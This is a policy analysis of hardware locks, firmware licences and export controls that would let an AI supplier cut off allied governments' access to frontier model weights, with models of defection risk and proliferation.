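Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie proposed a firmware licence in 2024 as the quickest option. He estimated that existing chips could support one within a year if they could verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and store a little data securely. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 could do all three. But the owner of a chip that has already left the factory would have to install the new firmware, and a partner considering changing sides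 would have good reason not to.

Nvidia has tried restricting chips in a similar way. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a graphics card limited to mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half its full speed, so that gamers could buy the cards before miners did. Nvidia said a check involving the chip, its firmware and its driver would prevent anyone from removing the limit. A few weeks later, the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that fully unlocked most of the restricted cards. A state would have far more resources than NiceHash, though a limit on one kind of calculation is probably harder to enforce than a lock on the whole chip.

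Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, spreads thousands of "security blocks" over the chip so that it doesn't rely on a single check. Each block performs a small task that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block does its task only while it has an allowance, so an attacker has to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

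An attacker can sometimes make a circuit skip a check by briefly changing its voltage or hitting it with a laser. This is unreliable even on one circuit, and it would have to work on thousands. An attacker could also cut and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but most of these tools can't resolve the parts of the newest chips. A single server with eight chips would have up to 80,000 blocks to defeat. If the blocks work as described, physical attacks are much less attractive here than against confidential computing.

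Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. A former partner would be a state openly attacking its own chips, which he treats as a more ambitious case. The state may also have secret ways of breaking common signature methods, so Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each licence would have to reveal 50 of them. After five years of monthly licences and occasional restarts, an attacker who had seen every licence would know about half the bits. Forging the next one would take about 33 million guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

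Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out of the chip and can enforce rules on its use. It could, for example, require a licence only for computations above a certain size, so a hospital could keep its chips running when a large data centre lost permission. The processor would also stop the chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, perhaps every three months, which would amount to a 90-day licence.

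If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses on it. Nobody could trigger this circuit remotely, which should reassure an ally that fears a hidden kill switch. But the ally could lose its chips to an accident that looked like tampering, and accidents are likely in wartime data centres. The enclosure must also let out the chip's heat, which is more than a kilowatt for the latest chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

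### Stolen keys and missing licences

Whoever steals the authority's private key can issue unlimited licences, and the thousands of blocks on each chip will accept them. Recovery would be difficult with Petrie's embedded design because the public key is part of the circuit, so the supplier can't replace it in chips it has already delivered. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Both would help, and the signatories could be allied governments.

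In 2022 hackers who had broken into Nvidia leaked two of its code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. The certificates were for ordinary computer programs, but the leak shows that a leading chipmaker can lose a signing key.

Losing the key would be worse for loyal allies than leaking it. If the authority lost every copy, nobody could renew a licence and all the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives spies another chance to steal the key.

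A licence can also lapse because someone forgets to renew it, even when the partners are on good terms. In December 2018, roughly 32 million people on O2's British network lost mobile data for most of a day because a certificate had expired in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson.

### How long a licence should last

If the authority issues 30-day licences and renews each one only when it runs out, a partner that breaks away the day after a renewal keeps full use of its chips for another 29 days. A government that planned the break would probably choose that day. It could use the time to run the model at full capacity, look for other chips and distil the model into a smaller one.

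As with couriered decryption keys, shorter licences reduce this period but make an interruption more dangerous for a loyal ally. The table compares four licence lengths. Its last column assumes that a siege, a cyberattack or a mistake stops all renewals for ten days, starting on a random day.

| Licence length | Use left if the partner breaks away one day after renewal | Average use left after a break on a random day | Chance that a ten-day outage stops a loyal ally's chips |
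|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 89 days | 45 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 29 days | 15 days | 33% |
| 7 days | 6 days | 3.5 days | 100% |
| 1 day | None | Half a day | 100% |

The supplier could renew licences early to protect allies during an outage, but this would also give a defector more time. If it restored every chip to a full 30 days each morning, a ten-day outage would never stop an ally's chips. But a government that took power in a sudden coup would then always have at least 29 days left, instead of 15 on average. Early renewal helps both a besieged ally and a defector because in both cases the chips stop receiving new licences.

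Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give an ally time to restore communications by another route. That seems reasonable for a data centre in a peaceful country with good connections. For a military site near a front line, a supplier that wanted the model to be dependable would probably have to accept licences of a month or more. The flexible design would let the authority change the interval later, for example by lengthening it when war looked likely. But an ally under that much pressure may also be more likely to change governments.

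### Why the weights can still get away

When an operating licence lapses, the chips stop working but the weights remain usable, so a partner with an unrestricted copy could move it from the licensed data centre to a server bought before licences existed. It could also use chips from a maker outside the scheme, such as China's Huawei, after some work on the software. One eight-chip server can be enough for a model like Kimi K3, and even a very strict licensing scheme is unlikely to keep eight unlocked chips away from a government.

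Licences would do more to limit the scale of use. If all of a partner's large data centres needed them, a break would leave the partner with only what it could run on unlocked chips, instead of national use.

To close the gap, the supplier would have to combine the licences with encryption that lets only particular licensed chips decrypt the weights. Those chips would need protection that a state couldn't break, since one successful extraction would make the licences irrelevant. Export controls on unlocked chips would also help by limiting how widely the partner could use an extracted copy. Installing licensed chips after delivery would not secure a copy that the partner could already read.

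The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues describe could enforce both the encryption and the licence. The same report also suggests using them without a renewable licence. A leading AI developer could give another state private, irrevocable access to a model, while the hardware prevented the state from changing the model or passing it on. A partner might trust this arrangement more than one with an expiry date. It would protect the supplier against onward transfer, but a former partner could keep using the model after changing sides.

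### What Congress and Nvidia have accepted

No government appears to require operating licences for AI chips. The closest US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The bill is mainly about locating chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. This mechanism could be a periodic inspection of the building instead of a technical feature. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner could move things before the inspectors arrived. This criticism is fair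 and would apply equally to inspections of a partner's weights.

The act also states that it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes this as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the wording it quotes only says that the act does not require them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would have Commerce assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that slow them down or switch them off, though it may be describing an earlier text. Either way, the act would not create operating licences, but it might lead Commerce to study them.

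The act's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 the act was due to go into the Senate's version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By November House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress was still negotiating in early December.

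One way to meet the act's requirement would be to measure how quickly a chip replies to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

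Location checks could reveal that a partner had shipped its chips to a rival, but not that a new government had begun using the chips in the same building after a realignment, or that someone had taken a copy of the weights away on a portable drive.

Nvidia set out its position in August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned it about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that they also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. The company argued that hackers could exploit such features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

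This is a good argument against a secret switch. It is weaker against an operating licence that every buyer knows about and can inspect, though an attacker who destroyed the signing keys or blocked renewals could still stop a great many chips, including those in hospitals. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that Nvidia's underlying worry is losing the trust of foreign customers, and notes that delay-based location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

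In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Foster's claim also covers only tracking, which is much easier than building a lock that a state can't break.

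Nvidia has since gone some way towards tracking chips on its own, saying on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a chip would stop working if its owner removed the software, so a partner that changed sides could presumably uninstall it and keep using the chips.

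## Whether a threat to cut off a partner is credible

A supplier could restrict its model weights to licensed chips, with licences that expire after 30 days. These controls would give it little power over its partner unless they worked when needed, the supplier was willing to use them, and the partner had agreed to take a model that included them.

Whether a supplier can cut off a partner depends mostly on how the model is deployed. The supplier can quickly end hosted access or stop a locked copy that is connected, but at an air-gapped site, a capable state that had prepared could probably extract the weights before the cutoff. A government planning to defect would prepare, so today's locks work best against loyal allies, which would leave the servers sealed as their contracts require and which the supplier has least reason to cut off.

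### The commitment problem

The supplier wants its partners to believe that it will cut off defectors and no one else. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. But the officials who can cut off a defector can also cut off a loyal partner, and they decide who counts as a defector. US officials might see an ally's refusal to join a war, or its purchase of Chinese telecoms equipment, as disloyalty even if the ally considers it ordinary politics.

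The supplier has what economists call a commitment problem, because it would gain by binding itself in advance but has no way to do so. It may sincerely promise to cut off only partners that defect, but that promise doesn't bind the next president, and the current one might break it in a bad quarrel. A reputation for cutting partners off quickly and without explanation would make defectors take the threat more seriously, but it would also make other partners trust the promise less.

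The June 2026 directive against Anthropic raised a further worry because no ally had provoked it. The Commerce Department was in a dispute with an American company over a jailbreak. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the department acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. A partner therefore has to consider the chance of losing its model over a dispute between others, as well as over one of its own.

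### A worked choice

Suppose a partner is choosing between a locked copy of a frontier model, worth 100 to it while the copy works, and an open-weight model that nobody can switch off, worth 60. If the supplier cut off the locked copy in a crisis, the partner would be left with a loss of 150, because it would have built its defences around the model.

Let p be the chance of a cut-off over the life of the arrangement. The locked copy is then worth 100(1 − p) − 150p on average, or 100 − 250p. The partner should accept it if that value exceeds 60, so p must be below 40/250, or 0.16. Over a ten-year arrangement, that is a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year.

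If the fallback improves from 60 to 80, the limit falls to 0.08. A better open-weight model thus makes an ally less tolerant of a switch, even if the ally's opinion of the supplier hasn't changed.

The calculation assumes that the partner picks one model and has no backup. The partner could instead run the locked copy and keep the open model installed as a backup. Suppose maintaining the backup lowers the partner's payoff by 10, and the disruption of switching to it in a crisis lowers it by another 40. The partner then gets 90 in normal times and 10 after a cut-off (60 − 10 − 40), so it can accept a cut-off risk of up to 0.375.

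| Value of the open-weight fallback | Highest acceptable risk without a backup | Highest acceptable risk with the fallback kept ready |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 55% |
| 60 | 16% | 38% |
| 80 | 8% | 17% |

With these numbers, keeping the backup is worthwhile whenever the partner puts the risk of a cut-off above about 6 per cent. But the backup also weakens the supplier's threat, because a cut-off would lower an unprepared partner's payoff by 250 (from 100 to −150) and a prepared partner's by only 80. The allies most comfortable accepting a switch, those with backups, therefore have the least to fear from it.

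How useful an open model is as a fallback also depends on the task. In mid-2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models at office work and coding but was much worse at breaking into networks. An intelligence agency might reasonably accept a locked American model for hacking while a ministry in the same government used an open model for paperwork.

In practice, p is hard to estimate. Companies have sold frontier models to the public only since about the end of 2022, and the US government has already cut off every foreign user once, which doesn't fit well with a risk under 2 per cent a year. But one event is a very small sample. That cut-off also lasted 18 days and didn't come during a war, so most allies lost far less than 150.

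### What it costs the supplier to act

Joint operations are probably the strongest restraint on a supplier that might cut off a partner. If American and allied officers plan from the same system, switching off the ally's copy disrupts the American side of the plan too. The threat is therefore least credible during a war they are fighting together, which is when the ally would lose most from a cut-off.

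Lost sales also affect whether a threat is credible. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them good commercial reasons not to withdraw service. But the Commerce Department doesn't earn that revenue, and in June it overrode the company that does. Its threats are more believable because it wouldn't bear the loss.

The loss of other allies' trust is harder to measure. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the directive with Edward Snowden's leak of American surveillance files in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The EU's highest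 court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a third is now before it.

The Snowden comparison supports Kerry's point about distrust, which has lasted for over a decade. It is weaker evidence of lost sales, since European governments still buy American cloud services on a large scale. Other allies may forgive a cut-off if the partner clearly broke its commitments. No other country left the F-35 programme when Washington expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system.

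The American record suggests that short cut-offs are fairly likely and long ones less so. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Even its arms embargo on Turkey in the 1970s ended after three years.

A supplier may also hesitate when it most needs to act, as the Carter administration did over Iran's F-14s in early 1979. Operating licences would help, because the chips stop working unless the supplier renews the licence. But refusing a renewal is still a visible and unfriendly act, and diplomats would press to extend the licence by another month.

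Even a threat that everyone believes may not keep a partner loyal. A government that changes sides to survive a revolution or end a war is very unlikely to reverse course to keep an AI model. The threat can't prevent such a government from defecting, though cutting off its access can limit the damage afterward.

### What allies said and did after June 2026

European politicians reacted to the directive much as one would expect from the commitment problem. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called it another "wake-up call", according to Kerry. CEPA reports that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe couldn't keep relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. President Macron of France gave a similar public warning.

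Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in June that the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. On 1 July, the day access to the models returned, he was looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU wanted to join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations the model to find flaws in their own systems. Meanwhile, Regnier said, the EU had access to a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, which is also an American company.

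Several of the plans that commentators connect with the directive were already under way. The Commission announced its technological sovereignty package, which covers cloud services, chips and AI models, before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK have announced that they intend to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Building one would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a projection that a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

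Some of the new releases are also weaker evidence than they look. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, promising access without borders, and that a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They write that none of this was coincidence, which may be true of the timing and the marketing. But training a large model takes more than a day or two, so both projects must have begun before the directive.

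They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. This is a real change in behaviour, but most of it probably reflects price, and the rise started long before June. A defence ministry also cannot switch as easily as OpenRouter's customers, who are largely developers and can change models with a line of code.

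Meanwhile, allies kept signing agreements with Washington. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Kerry counts 24 member governments. Joining a declaration is easy, so it isn't much stronger evidence than the angry speeches. NATO's later decisions are better evidence. It approved Amazon's cloud for sensitive data in September and adopted OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity AI in November.

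Governments spend large sums on their own AI, but mostly under programmes older than the directive, and mostly with American help. The Sovereign AI Index, which the Washington think tank CNAS published in April 2026, found that the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for over two-thirds of the disclosed investment. About 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The EU hopes to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, partly for four or five very large data centres, which would use imported chips.

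So far, the directive seems to have changed what allied governments say more than what they buy. Six months is a short time in public procurement, and the contracts they sign in 2027 and 2028 would be a fairer test. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments intend to work with the Americans where they can and build around them where they can't. Cohere has an interest in this being true because it sells to governments that want an alternative, but the record so far fits the claim quite well.

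### What the United Arab Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates openly accepted American control in return for support for its AI ambitions. Its AI partnership with the United States gave it a framework for a very large AI campus, with five gigawatts of power. In exchange, Woodward and Rogoyski report, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its technology cooperation with China. The chips, much of the expertise and the legal exposure remain American.

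This bargain concerns chips and data centres, and there is no public evidence that the Emirates received the weights of a closed frontier model. It still fits the worked example. Nobody else could have offered a comparable supply of chips, so the Emirates had a poor fallback and could tolerate a high risk.

The UAE has also hedged. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has trained its own open-weight models, called Falcon. Another Emirati model, K2-Think, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, so the limits on working with China evidently didn't stop an Emirati lab from using Chinese weights that anyone can download. After the June directive, an Emirati official told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls rather than have them "imposed".

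### Two views of retained control

Defenders of the switch can argue that if every delivered copy were unrestricted, a supplier would share its best model with very few governments, perhaps none. A supplier that can revoke access can risk sharing with a partner it only half trusts. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument for spreading ordinary models widely while ensuring that Washington can revoke access to the most advanced ones.

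There is some evidence that a supplier shares more readily when it can withdraw access later. When Commerce lifted the June controls, it kept the power to reimpose them, and Anthropic went ahead with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Commerce might have been slower to agree if it had thought the decision was final. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had also offered privileged access to "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in France. Both steps were easy because the models were hosted. It is less clear that locked copies would make such steps easy, because a supplier that doubts the lock will hold has to treat delivery as permanent.

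Critics answer that a supplier that keeps the ability to cut partners off ends up with fewer partners. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about states that exploit their control of global networks. They argue that coercion gives the other side a reason to leave, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. Their example is Galileo, a duplicate satellite system that allies paid for because they couldn't fully trust an assurance. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

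The critics are more convincing about Chinese models than about allies building their own. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. They say a determined state can match last year's models, but its adversaries may have this year's. They estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost a small state tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than ten million dollars.

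Governments seem aware of the difference in price. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts 40 government-backed language model projects that disclose how they build their models. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. Saif Khan, a former US official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models after the directive, "at least on the margin", and that seems about right.

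### China may stop publishing weights

An ally that uses Chinese models as its fallback depends on Beijing's willingness to let companies keep publishing them, which became less certain in 2026. In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source.

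On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. The draft exempts technology that is already public, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. Public comments closed on 15 November.

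Together, the exemptions would favour hosted access, which a Chinese company or the Chinese government could cut off, over new copies that a foreign government could keep. This is the opposite of what a state would want if it had adopted Chinese models so that the United States could not cut off its access.

Observers disagree about how much Beijing will restrict open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. Two weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) judged in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain free to download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect three tiers. Developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and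 the most sensitive models would stay in China.

Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that people have predicted a Chinese closure since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. Leaders of Chinese labs told visitors in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 while the October draft was pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). China also has a practical reason to stay open, since it is short of chips and free models win it users and developers. A tiered system seems the most likely outcome, and the models most useful for cyberattacks would probably be the first to become unavailable to the public.

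Beijing can't take back model weights that are already published. An ally with Kimi K3 on its own drives could keep it even if Chinese law changed, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to retain the weights they obtain and enough chips to run them. But the copy would fall further behind newer models each year. If the value of the fallback in the worked choice dropped from 60 to 30, the acceptable risk would rise from 16 to 28 per cent. If China stopped publishing weights, allies would therefore be more willing to accept a locked American model, even if Washington became no more trustworthy.

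Using Chinese models can also create dependence. Lawfare compares them with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another by adopting Chinese models uncritically. The telecoms comparison fits a country that takes Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers along with the weights, but it fits poorly when a ministry runs downloaded weights on its own Nvidia servers. That ministry faces more pressure from the United States, which has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models and controls many of the chips.

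### Making the promise believable

A notice period would give a loyal ally time to switch to an alternative. If three months' notice cut the loss from 150 to 50 in the worked choice, the acceptable risk would rise from 16 to 27 per cent. But a defector would have the same three months to copy, distil or extract whatever it could. The contract could grant notice only if the partner lets inspectors stay at the site. A loyal ally should be able to accept that condition, though inspectors can't check every drive.

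The supplier could instead promise compensation. It would deposit money in a neutral bank and forfeit it if an independent tribunal found that the supplier had cut off a partner without an agreed cause. A payment worth 100 would raise the limit to 27 per cent as well, and it wouldn't give a defector any extra time. The tribunal's ruling would come too late for an ally that needed the model in a war, and the money might be of little use by then.

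Shared control of the switch deals with the commitment problem more directly. Suppose the chips accept a licence signed by either the United States or Japan. Washington might refuse renewal in a quarrel with probability 0.2, above the partner's limit of 0.16. If Japan would join the refusal half the time, the partner's risk of being cut off falls to 0.1. Japan would probably also refuse if the partner's government had really changed sides.

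The rule has to let either government keep the model running on its own, because requiring both to sign the licence would give each a veto and make a cut-off more likely. Washington would probably resist this rule, since it could not stop an American model by itself. Even with the rule in place, Japan might not dare to renew a licence that Washington had refused.

Written guarantees would be easier to negotiate. Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington tell allies what level of capability they can expect, when it may restrict access and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, incident reporting and limits on onward transfer. Washington would revoke access only in emergencies, but it would still decide what counts as an emergency.

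RUSI suggests publishing the criteria for access and for trusted status, whereas the executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold. A president could still break published rules, but the other allies would see it, so breaking them would do more political damage.

Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. The pledge is useful, but a company normally has to obey an order while challenging it, and a cut-off as short as the one in June can end before a court rules.

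A supplier could also give each ally an unrestricted copy of an older model along with the locked frontier one. If the older model were no better than what anyone can already download, a defector would gain little from it. A loyal ally would have a fallback that didn't come from China and that it could keep running on its own chips after a cut-off.

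## What sharing does to forecasts of proliferation

Giving an ally an older model is fairly safe if unfriendly governments can already download something as good. For a frontier model, forecasters need to estimate how much sooner an unfriendly state gets a capability because the supplier shared the weights. Suppose a supplier gives its allies a model in January, an ally passes its copy to a rival in June, and nobody publishes an equally capable model until October. The rival gains a four-month head start. The same leak in November would have gained it nothing, because it could already have downloaded an equally capable model.

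### A model with ten partners

If each partner has the same small chance h of breaking away in any year, the chance that a given partner is still loyal after T years is exp(−hT), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the n partners also act independently, the chance that all of them are still loyal is the product of their individual chances, exp(−nhT). The chance that at least one has broken away is therefore 1 − exp(−nhT).

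In an illustrative case with ten partners, each with a break rate of 2 per cent a year, nhT over nine months is 10 × 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.15, and the chance of at least one break is 14 per cent. Over five years, nhT is 1 and the chance is 63 per cent.

Thieves can also take the weights from a loyal partner. If each site has a 3 per cent chance of theft a year, the combined rate is 5 per cent. The chance of losing at least one copy then rises to 31 per cent over nine months and 92 per cent over five years.

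The five-year figures apply to a supplier that keeps delivering new versions, so a partner that breaks away always has a recent one. If the supplier delivers one model and stops, a break in the fourth year will probably release a model no more capable than those anyone can download by then.

For a single model, the rival's average head start is more useful. If others catch up after L years, a break after t years gives the rival a head start of L − t years. The average over all possible break dates, counting zero if no break happens before others catch up, is L − (1 − exp(−nhL))/(nh). When breaks are rare, this is close to nhL²/2.

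With a lag of nine months, the rival's average head start is about 20 days, or 45 days with theft included. The average is small because in most cases the rival gets no head start. When a partner breaks away in time, the rival gains between four and five months on average. Halving the lag cuts the average head start to roughly a quarter of its length, because partners have less time to break away and each break gives the rival less of a head start.

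Partners differ in risk, so the choice of partners can matter much more than their number. Suppose nine partners each have a break rate of 0.2 per cent a year and a tenth has a rate of 10 per cent. The chance of at least one break within nine months is 8.5 per cent with all ten and 1.3 per cent without the tenth.

### Breaks that happen together

The Soviet Union lost all six of its remaining Warsaw Pact allies between 1989 and 1991, largely for the same reasons. Unified Germany inherited East Germany's MiG-29 fighters, and NATO pilots were soon practising against them. A supplier of AI models could also lose several partners at once through its own behaviour, since an order like the June 2026 directive affects every foreign customer. A newly discovered flaw in one kind of chip could expose the locked copies at every site that uses it.

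For a given average rate, such clustering makes a leak less likely. Suppose each partner's yearly chance of breaking away is 0.5 per cent in 95 per cent of years and 30.5 per cent in the rest, when there is a crisis. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten partners breaks away in a year falls from 18 to 9 per cent, because many of the breaks happen together. This helps a supplier of AI models more than it would help a supplier of aircraft, because the first unrestricted copy to leak causes most of the harm.

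However, clustering makes a good record misleading. In this example, there is a 60 per cent chance of ten years without a crisis. A supplier that had seen only calm years would estimate the rate at about 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the true average.

### How often alliances end, and how often they turn hostile

A defection rate of 2 per cent a year means that a partner stays loyal for 50 years on average, but most alliances end sooner. A Brookings Institution count of 63 major military alliances over five centuries found that only ten lasted more than 40 years and that collective-defence alliances lasted 15 years on average. If the rate were constant, a 15-year average would mean that about 6.7 per cent ended each year.

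But countries often stay on good terms after an alliance ends. Treaties expire, serve their purpose or give way to new ones. CENTO, an alliance that the United States backed in the Middle East, collapsed in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left. Iran became an enemy of the United States, but Turkey stayed in NATO, and Pakistan was soon helping the CIA to arm the Afghans. The American defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, and the United States has sold Taiwan weapons ever since.

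NATO's record is much better than the average. Its members other than the United States have together spent about 1,400 years in the alliance, and none has left to join a rival. When an event hasn't happened in N trials, statisticians use 3/N as a rough upper limit on its rate, which here gives 0.2 per cent per member per year. Greece, Turkey and Portugal all had coups while they were members. Portugal probably came closest to changing sides. Communists joined its government after the 1974 revolution, and the allies denied it access to NATO's nuclear secrets for a time.

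I would not be safe to treat 0.2 per cent as a firm limit, though.

The members share one main threat and one protector, so their combined 1,400 years amount to far fewer independent trials. The figure also leaves out members that break an understanding without leaving, as Turkey did when it bought a Russian air defence system.

The table applies several rates to ten partners and leaves out theft. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ended alliances turn hostile, so the one-in-five figure is a guess.

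| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate per partner | At least one break in nine months | At least one break in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from NATO's record | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 15-year average life, one ending in five hostile | 1.3% | 10% | 49% |
| Illustrative rate | 2% | 14% | 63% |
| 15-year average life, every ending hostile | 6.7% | 39% | 96% |

Studies of why states abandon alliances are more helpful for judging particular partners. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* (2007) that states were more likely to break an agreement after a change in a member's power, political institutions or other alliances. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied peacetime alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that non-democratic states became more likely to break their commitments when a new leader relied on different groups in society for support,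 but democratic states did not. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than others.

A supplier could reasonably use a rate near the NATO figure for an established democracy and several per cent for a government that depends on one ruler. These studies cover formal treaties, mostly from before 1990, and a state can break a treaty without giving away any technology. The studies are therefore better for ranking partners than for setting an exact rate.

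Even less evidence supports the 3 per cent figure for theft. Two AI companies are known to have lost weights through recipients they had approved. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone posted the files publicly about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Meta had approved many recipients, so its rate of leaks per recipient may still have been low. A defence ministry would guard its copy better, but it would also attract more capable thieves.

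### What nuclear assistance did to proliferation

Political scientists have tested whether helping a country with nuclear technology makes it more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat, and more likely to succeed.

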